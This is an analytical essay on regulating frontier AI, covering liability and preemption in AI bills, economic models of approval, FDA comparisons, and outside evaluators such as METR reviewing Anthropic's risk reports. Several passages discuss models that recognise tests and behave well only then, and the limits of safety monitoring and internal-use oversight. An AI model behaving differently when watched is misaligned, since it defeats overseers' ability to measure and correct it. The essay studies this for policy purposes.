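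The principle leaves the question of who pays to other law, which also holds the operator responsible. Under the main international conventions on nuclear liability, the operator must carry insurance and pay for an accident, up to a limit, whether or not it was at fault. In the United States, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) concerned Karen Silkwood, a laboratory worker contaminated with plutonium from the Oklahoma plant where she worked. The federal government regulates nuclear safety almost exclusively, and the company argued that it had largely complied with the rules. The Supreme Court still ruled, five to four, that federal law did not bar the jury's award of $10 million in punitive damages under state law.

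The rule carries over fairly well to a company that runs its own model and can watch, restrict or switch it off. It fits less well once a developer has published a model's weights, since whoever downloads them becomes an operator too.

### What the AI bills would do

Anthropic (2026) took a position close to the nuclear rule in its June policy framework, writing that following a federal regime should not in itself "confer immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. These protections differ in strength. Immunity bars the claim, while a safe harbour bars it only if the company has met stated conditions. A presumption allows the claim but requires the injured person to prove that the company was careless despite its approval. Texas has had a presumption of this kind for FDA-approved drug warnings since 2003, and Michigan gave makers of approved drugs near-immunity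 from 1995 until it repealed the law in 2023.

The clause goes against the company's apparent interest, which makes it more credible, but a policy paper is not binding. The framework would also allow a strict enough federal law to displace state rules on specific matters such as testing for catastrophic risk, but not common-law claims (those based on judges' rulings). The company's October draft bill would override certain state laws, including some in California, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

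The draft SAFE AI Act would do more than preserve existing claims. Hashim and colleagues report that it would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That fits an agent that breaks into another company's computers while doing an ordinary task. The wrecked hospital is a less clear case because the customer intended the damage, so the hospital might have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The bill's outline also includes civil penalties, but these would punish the developer without compensating the hospital.

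California's SB 813, a 2025 bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models. Early versions gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage. Certification was voluntary, so this legal protection was the incentive to accept outside scrutiny. The weakness was that certifiers would gain by attracting developers, and developers would prefer a certificate that was easier to get, so certifiers would have a reason to set lax standards.

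The FRONTIER Act is harder to interpret. Section 9 of the July text limits state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure. It keeps "generally applicable laws" that do not target AI developers, and negligence law looks like one of those. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* read the June draft from which the bill came as leaving product liability to the states. But section 9 never mentions lawsuits, and it covers any "other requirement" a state might enforce. In *Riegel* the Court counted a duty that a jury enforces as a requirement. A developer could argue that a verdict for failing to warn the public about a catastrophic risk imposes a new disclosure obligation.

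A sentence preserving common-law claims would remove most of this doubt, but not all of it. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft AI bill from March has one, according to the National Law Review. Under the federal car-safety statute, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a maker from common-law liability. Yet in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) the Supreme Court blocked a claim that a 1987 Accord should have had an airbag, because the government had deliberately given makers a choice of restraints. Trahan's November revision, which spares stronger state laws, weakens the developer's argument, but its exact wording will matter.

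Section 5 of the July text gives independent verification organisations much clearer protection. They would be immune from every claim arising from a catastrophic risk in a model they had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury through wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) does not mention the immunity. Without it, a small auditing firm might refuse the work, because it could not survive a claim for a billion-dollar disaster. But a verifier that was merely careless would lose at most its licence, and the government would probably be immune as well, so a victim's compensation would depend on a claim against the developer, which section 9 leaves uncertain.

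### The case for a shield

Companies want to know in advance what they must do, and a regulator's instructions give them little certainty if a jury can still find them careless after they comply. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 proposed protecting AI developers from some lawsuits in return for disclosing their training data and evaluation methods. According to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, she said it would set "predictable standards". The bill had no cosponsors.

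Capping developers' liability and requiring insurance, as the nuclear conventions do, gives developers certainty, as a shield from lawsuits would, but still gives victims some compensation. The Institute for Security and Technology, reviewing a June framework for AI legislation, argued that liability without a blanket safe harbour would give a developer's other duties consequences. It also criticised the framework for stating this principle without a workable standard. That is a fair criticism of many pro-liability proposals, since an undefined duty gives a careful developer little guidance.

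The industry's other main argument is uniformity. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a panel in December that differing state rules were especially expensive for small companies. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could match the strongest state protections and let ordinary conflict preemption settle direct contradictions between state and federal law. Congress could also make the lawsuits uniform. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers for defective design or failure to warn, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The desire for one national rule therefore doesn't justify barring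 lawsuits.

In *Riegel*, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that the FDA is better placed than a jury to judge a design, because a jury sees the patient the design hurt but not the patients it saved, while the FDA has to weigh both. A jury in an AI case could likewise see only the people a model harmed, and fear of such verdicts could keep useful models off the market. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, found a similar effect in medical implants, where patenting fell sharply after lawsuits frightened the companies that supplied the materials.

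The reply is that the experts judged only the evidence they had at the time. The *Wyeth* majority pointed out that the FDA had 11,000 drugs to watch and that makers knew more about their own products. Lawsuits uncover hazards that the agency missed. In a model bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risk, makes the same point about AI developers, which control the training data, test results and design choices. A companion bill would hold them strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness. But the Institute for Law & AI told Congress that courts may be slow, penalise the wrong actors and leave some victims with nothing.

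There is less evidence than either side suggests on whether protecting makers from lawsuits makes products more dangerous, and some of it favours protection. A 1994 law ended most lawsuits against makers of small aircraft once a plane was 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012) that a plane's chance of an accident fell after that age. Owners and pilots apparently took more care when they could no longer expect the maker to pay. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reviewed studies of small aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010) and found none showing that liability had made the products safer. They think regulators and customers already push makers of widely sold products hard enough on safety.

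Those results depend on who gets hurt. A pilot can inspect the plane, fly more carefully or buy a better one. The hospital in the example did not buy the model and may not have known it existed. Congress made a similar distinction in 1994, when it let people who were not aboard the plane keep suing its maker. It also withheld the shield from makers that had knowingly misled the FAA.

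## What a regulator knows when it decides

The FAA group that let Boeing leave MCAS out of the 737 MAX manual had the power to refuse, but it lacked information held by Boeing that would have given it a reason to.

### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes "formal authority", the right to decide, from "real authority", effective control over the decision. A company's shareholders have formal authority over its directors, but the directors may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp whatever their divisions propose.

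In their model, a boss and a subordinate can carry out one project or none. The projects look identical until somebody investigates, and at least one is a disaster. Either person can put in effort for a chance to learn what every project is worth. They prefer different projects, though the subordinate's favourite still has some value for the boss. If the boss learns what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If she learns nothing and the subordinate makes a proposal, her best choice is to accept it, because otherwise she must pick blindly or do nothing.

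Suppose the boss has a 30% chance of learning the facts and the subordinate has an 80% chance. The boss chooses the project 30% of the time. The subordinate's proposal goes through 56% of the time (80% of the remaining 70%), and nothing happens in the other 14%. The boss could overrule every proposal, but the subordinate makes most of the decisions. If the boss gets busier and her chance of learning the facts falls to 10%, the subordinate's proposal goes through 72% of the time.

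An agency with a fixed staff is in the same position when developers submit more models. Urgency makes this worse because, as Aghion and Tirole show, the shorter a product's useful life, the less time it is worth spending on checks. A 30-day review takes up less than 1% of the life of a drug sold for ten years, but a sixth of the life of an AI model that its developer replaces after six months.

A regulator with veto-only power is weaker than this boss because, even when it knows everything, it cannot substitute a release of its own. But it has less reason to accept proposals blindly. In the main version of the model, the boss rubber-stamps proposals because they never leave her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that the result changes if the subordinate might propose something harmful and can prove which projects are harmless. The boss can then refuse to approve anything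 until she sees the proof, which gets her the information she needs without investigating.

An AI regulator can get evidence from developers more easily under prior approval, because a developer that sends none gets no release. Under a power to object, a developer with unfavorable test results benefits from withholding them, so the same agency with the same staff would probably learn less.

### What a test result tells the regulator

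Suppose that one model in 20 is dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous, and the test flags 40 of them and misses 10. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models and passes 855. In total, the test passes 865 models, of which 10 (1.2%) are dangerous, and flags 135, of which 40 (about 30%) are dangerous.

| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Risk after a clean result | Risk after a flag |
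|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 30% |
| 30% | 3.9% | 14% |
| None, because dangerous models recognise the test and behave well | 5.5% | 0% |

With no test, the risk is 5%. The test in the last row is worse than no test because it flags only safe models, so a model that passes is slightly more likely to be unsafe than an untested one.

Whether a clean result is good enough depends on how the regulator compares the harm of a dangerous release with the benefit of a safe one. If it thinks the harm is 49 times as large, it should approve a model only when the risk is below 2%. With the better test, it should approve models that pass and refuse those that don't. Most of its refusals will still be wrongful, since 95 of the 135 flagged models are safe. With the test that catches 30% of dangerous models, it should refuse every model, because even a clean result leaves too much risk.

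A second test would help if its errors had nothing to do with those of the first. Passing two independent tests of the better kind would leave a risk of about 0.3%. But a model that passes the first test because it detects that it is being tested may well pass the second for the same reason.

Real regulators don't know these percentages. To measure how many dangerous models a test catches, someone has to try it on models already known to be dangerous, and few exist. A regulator can see that a model passed without knowing whether the first row of the table applies or the last.

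### Who pays for the tests, and when they stop

Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study what happens when an applicant pays for the research and a regulator decides whether to approve the product. Both start with the same estimate of how likely the product is to be good. At every moment the applicant can run more tests, apply for approval or give up, and both sides see the results as they come in. The regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. The applicant earns the same from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it tests only to persuade the regulator.

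They compare three sets of rules, which they match loosely to the history of American drug law. Under the first, the developer can apply for approval only once, and the regulator must say yes or no. The developer stops testing as soon as the evidence is just enough for a yes, which in the example above is when the risk has fallen to exactly 2%. The regulator then expects no net benefit from the release, and the developer gets the whole gain. The developer therefore has an advantage over the regulator in gathering evidence, as it does in bargaining over safeguards.

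Under the second set of rules, the regulator can ask for more evidence instead of deciding. Because it doesn't pay for the tests, it requires a lower risk, say 1%, before approving. Getting approval then costs more, so the developer gives up sooner on models with poor early results, including some that further tests would have shown to be safe.

Under the third arrangement, the regulator commits to a standard before the research starts. Its best choice is somewhere in between, perhaps 1.5%, because a more lenient standard persuades the developer to keep testing doubtful models for longer. Henry and Ottaviani find that the regulator and the developer both do better this way than when the regulator can keep asking for more evidence.

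Which rules are best for society depends on what testing and delay cost. If both were free, leaving the applicant in control would let too many harmful products through, and a regulator that committed to a standard would make no mistakes. Henry and Ottaviani find that realistic costs largely reverse this ranking. A regulator with more power to say no discourages more research, and it sets its standard too high because it ignores the applicant's profits. Strictness can therefore reduce what everyone learns about doubtful products. The argument is strongest for drugs, because drug trials need patients and AI tests don't, although delay can be very expensive for an AI developer.

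The main model assumes that the applicant loses nothing if an approved product does harm. This assumption matters a great deal for AI. A developer that expects victims to sue would want to know about any danger in order to protect itself, so a shield from lawsuits would remove one of its reasons to test.

The regulator also sees every result. Henry and Ottaviani say that nothing would change if the applicant could keep its results private until it chose to show them, as long as the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. The testing example shows why that condition matters. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing the better test. Suppose the developer gets up to five tries, with trivial changes between them, and truthfully reports only the pass. If the tries are independent, a dangerous model has a 67% chance of passing at least once, and the chance that a model with a reported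 pass is dangerous rises from 1.2% to 3.4%.

### When the timing of an application is evidence

The developer usually knows more than the regulator before any formal testing starts. In *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, Carpenter and Ting analyse a firm that has private information about its product. The firm can run up to two tests, which the regulator also sees, and can apply for approval at any stage or drop the product. The regulator can only accept or reject the application. Both want good products on the market, but the regulator sets a higher bar.

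Suppose the regulator will approve any product with an expected quality of at least 42 out of 100. One product in five is strong, with an expected quality of 40 before testing. The rest are weak, with an expected quality of 20. Only the firm knows which kind it has. One successful test raises a strong product's expected quality to 50 and a weak one's to 33, and a second success would raise the weak one's to 43. Each test costs the firm half a point, and applying costs 20.

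A firm now applies after one success. The regulator would like to approve only the strong products, but it can't tell them from the weak ones. If it approved them all, every weak firm would apply immediately and the average quality of applicants would be only 39. In one solution of the model, the regulator rejects about 19% of these early applications, just enough to make a weak firm indifferent between applying now and testing again. More than half of the weak firms then keep testing, which raises the average quality of early applicants to exactly 42.

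The average product started at 24, so the veto has had a large effect here. But 48% of early approvals still go to weak products, and 52% of rejected applicants have strong ones. Carpenter and Ting conclude more generally that a regulator can deter the worst applications but can't pick out the products that fall just short.

They also predict that after short testing, the regulator will wrongly approve more products from large firms. Tests are cheap for large firms, so the regulator would expect one with a weak product to keep testing, and it takes an early application as a sign of confidence. After long testing they predict the opposite, because a small firm that has kept paying for expensive tests looks more credible.

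Carpenter and Ting tested this against FDA decisions. Of 1,071 drugs, about 6% were later withdrawn in at least one other highly developed country, which they treat as a sign of a bad approval. Among large firms' drugs with long development times, withdrawals fell as firm size rose, as the model predicts. Among drugs with short development times, the link was in the predicted direction but too weak to distinguish from chance. They also used later label changes to measure errors in a smaller set of 196 drugs, and found some support for both predictions. Foreign withdrawals and label changes are rough measures of error, and other differences between firms could explain part of the pattern.

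### How far frontier AI meets the conditions for approval

The regulators in these models know what the product is and see all the tests. Carpenter and Ezell set out the conditions that make this roughly true for drugs, and in 2024 they doubted that frontier AI met them. Their conditions are useful for checking what a regulator could know at the end of 2026.

The agency has to be able to identify the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so data from thousands of patients who took it can be combined. But customers can retrain an AI model on their own data or connect it to software that gives it new abilities, and test results for the original may not apply to the altered version. When a company runs the model on its own servers, the agency can at least ask the company which version it is using, but once the weights are public, nobody can list all the versions.

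The regulator also has to know who the producers are. This requirement is easier to meet for AI, because training a frontier model is so expensive that only a few companies can do it. Many more businesses build products on those models. These businesses can make a model riskier, but usually know less about it than its developer does.

Measuring the risk is harder. Drug regulators know that many drugs damage the liver and have established ways of measuring the damage. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testing with the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices. Testers can look only for dangers they have thought of, and results can shift for trivial reasons. Anthropic warned in November that a safety score may depend on whether the questions are multiple-choice and on the order of the answers, as Ryan reports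 in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. The company had also temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, after incidents of its own. That makes testing safer but leaves less evidence about how models behave online.

A model may also behave well in a test because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a drug can't recognise a trial. For an AI regulator, this awareness means that more tests of the same kind may not move a model up the table in the earlier example.

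The regulator must be able to see that testing took place. A company needs the FDA's permission before it tries a new drug on people, so the agency knows about a trial before the results exist. The United States has no register of AI tests, which developers run on their own computers. Even the drug system has gaps after approval. Companies had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 but had completed only 26 of them five years later, according to a study that Carpenter and Ezell cite.

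The regulator must also be able to see which models are being developed. Drug companies find it hard to sell a medicine in secret, partly because insurers won't pay for it. But an AI developer can use a new model inside the company for months without selling it to anyone. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that the firms that rent out computing power could report very large training runs. These reports would show that a model exists, but not what its developer does with it.

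Using a model internally may be more dangerous than releasing it. Anthropic's August report argues that some kinds of misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend, are more likely to cause a catastrophe when the company uses the model than when customers do. A regulator that can only block releases has no power over internal use. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for an AI approval system modelled on aircraft certification, lists unauthorised internal use first among its five main difficulties. It would require companies to get permission before they train a large model, and would monitor the training. Anthropic does review models before using them internally. But Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, complains that its separate compliance framework has no binding rules on internal use, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

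Carpenter and Ezell thought the biggest obstacles were the difficulty of enforcing the testing rules and the lack of well-established measures of catastrophic risk, and both problems remain. They also expected regulators to learn, as drug regulators did over most of a century, but worried that the worst AI risks might not leave time for that.

### What outside evaluators saw in 2026

The best evidence of what an outsider can learn about a frontier developer comes from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a one-month pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR later reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report, on very different terms.

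The first review appeared in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or deleted any part of it, but did neither. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they based this mainly on the models not being capable enough, and less on safeguards and training. They considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

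In the testing example, Anthropic had reported a clean result, but METR couldn't tell how many dangerous models the test would catch. A conclusion that the risk is low may also become outdated quickly. If it rests mainly on the models' limited capabilities, a more capable model would undermine it.

Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, and these made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of Congress who read only the public report would therefore have been more reassured than the people who read the internal one.

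Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and a large amount of other internal data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. It also thought those models could plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had revised that threshold in the August report, so METR was checking the company against a threshold it could change itself.

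METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself was the main reason, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR had examined about 11 weeks of data and interviewed employees, and part of the evidence came from models that the company hadn't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the findings, points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed. A regulator that sees a model only when a company applies to release it would lack the same evidence.

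METR needed eleven weeks to work out whether one company's progress had sped up and how much of that was due to AI. Officials would get less time than that with a model under either the June executive order or the American AI Security Act.

Anthropic could still remove non-public information from the November review. METR had the right to say when that had happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing information. It reported that some of the findings that most influenced its view of the risk had been removed. Readers therefore know that part of the argument is missing, but they have to trust METR about what it contains.

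### Voluntary access, paid evaluators and government staff

METR's access depends on the companies' consent. Donations fund it, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies let it use their models for free. In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like employees have, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks.

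*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw, and is too close to the company. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's evaluators. The criticism of METR's authority is hard to answer. But the October review was blunt about the weaknesses of Anthropic's evidence even though the company could have stopped its publication, so social ties haven't prevented METR from criticising Anthropic.

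AI oversight is also small compared with bank oversight. US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and bank regulators receive hundreds or thousands of measurements from each bank every quarter. Bank supervisors also have legal authority, which METR lacks.

Paid private evaluators, such as the verification organisations in the FRONTIER Act, would have a steadier income and could specialise. Anthropic's draft bill would bar fees that depend on the result, but an evaluator would still want developers to choose it again, as would the certifiers in California's SB 813. Even an honest developer has a reason to avoid a strict evaluator. In the testing example, 95 of the 950 safe models are falsely flagged, and a more lenient test would have been better for each of their developers. The agency would also be further from the evidence.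 If it sees only the evaluator's verdict and lacks the staff to question it, the evaluator in effect makes the decision, and the developer may have chosen that evaluator.

Placing government evaluators inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act draft proposes, comes closest to meeting the conditions for drug approval. The evaluators could see tests as they happened, including failed ones, and could watch models the company never planned to sell. The company couldn't end their access if it disliked their findings. Congress would have to fund enough evaluators, and they would need the skill to understand what they saw.

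Companies might also be less open with an official whose report could stop a release than they were with METR, which can't block anything. METR described its access to Anthropic's data on AI research as unprecedented. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate whose interests clash with the boss's tells her less when she has the power to overrule him, because she would overrule him more often if she knew more. A legal duty to hand over documents would only partly solve this, because evaluators often don't know which documents to ask for.

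Better access would also change who has to answer for a mistake. Thompson excuses some people who acted in ignorance from responsibility, and an agency that briefly reviews whatever a company sends can often use that excuse. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal scholars that directors and parent companies should bear more liability when they oversee fewer activities, since they have more real control over each one. An agency with staff inside a handful of AI companies would be in a similar position. If a model it approved did serious harm, the agency would have to show that its staff couldn't have seen the danger, or explain why it approved the model after they saw it.

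## What pushes a regulator to refuse too much or too little

An agency with staff inside every AI company might know fairly well how likely a model is to be dangerous, but it would still have to decide how much danger to accept. That depends on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous model or block a safe one, and either mistake may affect the officials differently from everyone else.

### How much risk to accept

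Let p be the chance that a model is dangerous, A the loss from a wrongful approval and R the loss from a wrongful refusal. Approving the model has an expected loss of p × A. Refusing it is a mistake only if the model is safe, so refusing has an expected loss of (1 − p) × R. Refusing is better when p × A > (1 − p) × R, which simplifies to p > R/(R + A).

If a wrongful approval and a wrongful refusal are equally bad, an official should refuse any model with a risk above 50%. If a wrongful approval is nine times as bad, the limit is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the limit is 1%. Only the ratio matters, so an official who cares half as much about both mistakes makes the same decisions.

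Suppose a wrongful approval costs the public 9 points and a wrongful refusal costs it 1. The official may see different costs.

| Whose costs | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal | Refuse when the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public's | 9 | 1 | 10% |
| An official who thinks a disaster would end their career | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| An official whose superiors want approvals | 9 | 3 | 25% |

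Suppose 100 models each have a 5% chance of being dangerous. The public would lose 45 points (5 × 9) if the regulator approved them all and 95 if it refused them all. The frightened official refuses them, so the public loses 50 points more than it had to. If the risk is 20% instead, the public would lose 180 points from approval and 80 from refusal. The official under pressure approves them, so the public loses 100 points more than it had to.

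The frightened official may also ignore good tests. In the earlier testing example, a model that passed the better test still had a 1.2% chance of being dangerous, so this official would refuse every model, even those that passed.

The default outcome can also affect how much blame officials risk. If people blame an agency less for staying silent than for signing an approval, officials with a power to object risk less blame when they wrongly let a model through. They will then let through some models that they would have refused under prior approval.

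### Fewer new drugs after 1962

Critics of the FDA think its officials are like the frightened official in the table, because the victims of a wrongful refusal are hard to see. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) makes this case. The best-known attempt to measure the harm concerns the 1962 drug amendments, which required proof that a drug worked.

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before) a year in the United States from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the fall would have happened without the 1962 amendments, the economist Sam Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to predict the number of new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports a prediction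 of 41 a year after 1962, so Peltzman attributed the whole fall to the amendments. A comparison with Britain supported this conclusion. The United States had 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

A fall in the number of new drugs may not be a loss, since Congress wanted to keep useless ones off the market. Peltzman therefore estimated the value of new drugs from what patients bought, and checked the results against experts' evaluations. The effective drugs that never reached the market would have been worth far more to patients than the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. Peltzman put the net cost to patients at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on their drug purchases.

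Mulligan (2021), who broadly agrees with Peltzman, points out in *Peltzman Revisited* that the hardest part was estimating how many of the missing drugs would have been useless. He notes that drugs the American Medical Association judged ineffective were more common before 1963 than after. But they made up a slightly larger share of drug sales after the amendments, so it isn't clear that the new rules stopped patients from wasting money on them.

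There are reasons for caution about Peltzman's prediction, which depends on only 15 years of data. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments, and a model fitted to those years would be expected to account for that fall. The article also leaves out the amendments' effect on drug safety, which Peltzman covered elsewhere. The subject was contentious from the start. A 1977 essay hosted by the Cato Institute says studies of whether the FDA refused too many drugs met an "exceedingly chilly reception".

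Even if Peltzman was right about the cost, his study does not show that officials feared blame, because Congress raised the standard and the FDA may just have applied it. A legislature that finds its regulator too strict should first check whether the law requires that strictness.

Mulligan adds that when people can't get an approved treatment, some turn to unproven remedies outside the FDA's control, as they did before Covid-19 vaccines were available. A company that can't buy a blocked AI model might likewise download a weaker one with no safeguards.

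### One threshold for every disease

A regulator can be too strict and too lenient at the same time if it applies one standard to very different products. Drug trials usually use a threshold of 2.5%, which means a drug with no effect has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated which threshold would do the least harm for each disease. It was between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which makes the usual threshold much too strict, and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, which makes it too lenient.

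The method uses the same reasoning as the refusal rule. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) uses an earlier version of it and measures harm on a scale from 0 (perfect health) to 1 (death). The paper puts the harm of taking a useless drug with side effects at 0.07. It puts the harm of missing out on a drug that works at 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

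With those costs, the refusal rule would reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if the chance that it was useless exceeded 91%. For prostate cancer the limit would be about 42%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also counted harm during the trial, because volunteers may take a useless drug and a longer trial delays a good one. They found that the usual threshold was also too strict for cirrhosis of the liver and too loose for diabetes. *A Deadly Caution* praises this paper and calls the FDA "far too conservative", but the paper's results for prostate cancer and diabetes suggest that the usual threshold is too loose for those diseases.

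These calculations simplify a lot. They assume that, before its trial, every drug has an even chance of working, and they use the same figure for side effects for every disease. They also leave out how companies would respond. If the threshold for pancreatic cancer rose to 25%, companies would have more reason to test weak drugs, and fewer than half of the drugs in trials might then work.

But Montazerhodjat and Lo also work backwards from a threshold to the severity of disease that would justify it, which could help a legislature hold a regulator to account. With the usual trial sizes, a threshold of 2.5% would be right for a disease with a severity of only about 0.02. That implies that wrongly refusing a good drug does less than a third as much harm per patient as approving a useless one. A legislature could similarly use the risks an AI regulator refuses to work out how much worse the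 regulator considers a wrongful approval than a wrongful refusal, and could ask the regulator to defend that figure.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Deadlines push a regulator to refuse too little. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees in return for promises of faster decisions. By 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drug applications within ten months. Missing the deadline would cause trouble for the agency, so a reviewer with doubts about a drug had a reason to approve it rather than ask for more time.

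In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist behind several of the FDA studies above, published evidence with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn that this was happening. They found that 14% of the drugs the FDA approved near a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the figures, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. A senior official added that the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

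Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five "black box" warnings, the strongest kind on a drug's label, but said the FDA's own records had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline, 15% later received a black box warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 others. Those percentages represent only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few mistakes in the data could change the result a lot.

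In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter and other colleagues. After correcting errors in the data and controlling for other differences between drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and safety problems. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had a stake in the answer, though that doesn't make the corrections wrong.

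*Era of faster FDA drug approval has also seen increased black-box warnings* (2014) compared drugs from before and after the 1992 law. Later drugs were more likely to receive a new black box warning or leave the market (26.7 per 100, compared with 21.2 for earlier drugs), but many things besides deadlines changed over that time. Mulligan cites a 2008 study by Philipson and colleagues, which found that the 1992 reforms greatly benefited patients with little loss of safety. Deadlines probably push some doubtful products through, but the drug evidence doesn't establish how many.

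AI regulators would have much less time than FDA reviewers, as little as 30 days under the American AI Security Act. If officials let that deadline pass, they could allow a release without ever recording that they thought it was safe, whereas an FDA reviewer had to sign an approval.

### Reputation

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Carpenter argues that the agency's main motive is to protect its reputation. Its power depends on what Congress, drug companies, doctors, scientists, patients and others think of it. Companies take its demands seriously partly because doctors trust its judgement, and Congress gives it more freedom when it seems competent.

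An agency might delay partly because it can turn a refusal into an approval after seeing more evidence, while withdrawing an approval means admitting a public mistake. Public pressure can also push an agency to approve sooner. In 1988, AIDS activists protested outside the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs, which made the agency's slowness visible and embarrassing. Under the refusal rule, the protests made a wrongful refusal worse for the agency.

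Carpenter explains agency decisions by reputation, not simply by officials' fear for their jobs. An agency may refuse a powerful company to win scientists' respect, even when an approval would be easier for everyone involved. But reputation can explain strictness and leniency equally well, so a prediction of what an agency will do has to specify in advance which audience the agency cares about most.

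The account also has critics, including Marcia Angell, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, who reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books*. In an exchange there, Carpenter objected to her picture of a passive agency, pointing out that the FDA's new leaders had dismissed some medical device regulators, reopened old approvals and more than doubled their warning letters about advertising to consumers. That evidence slightly weakens his case, because if new leaders made the agency tougher, it matters who appoints them.

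A new AI agency might also struggle to build a reputation by refusing dangerous models. The FDA's refusal of thalidomide built the agency's reputation because other countries had sold the drug, so Americans could see the harm they had avoided. If a developer withholds a blocked model everywhere, nobody sees the harm it would have done. The agency would get little credit for a correct refusal, and the developer would still complain.

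### Industry and foreign competition

Economists call a regulator captured when it starts to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Critics worried about this at the FDA because company fees covered about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on new drug reviews in 2008. An agency can also depend on companies for expertise. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation had about 30 staff in July 2026 and had received about $30 million in total funding since 2024 (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, *War on the Rocks*).

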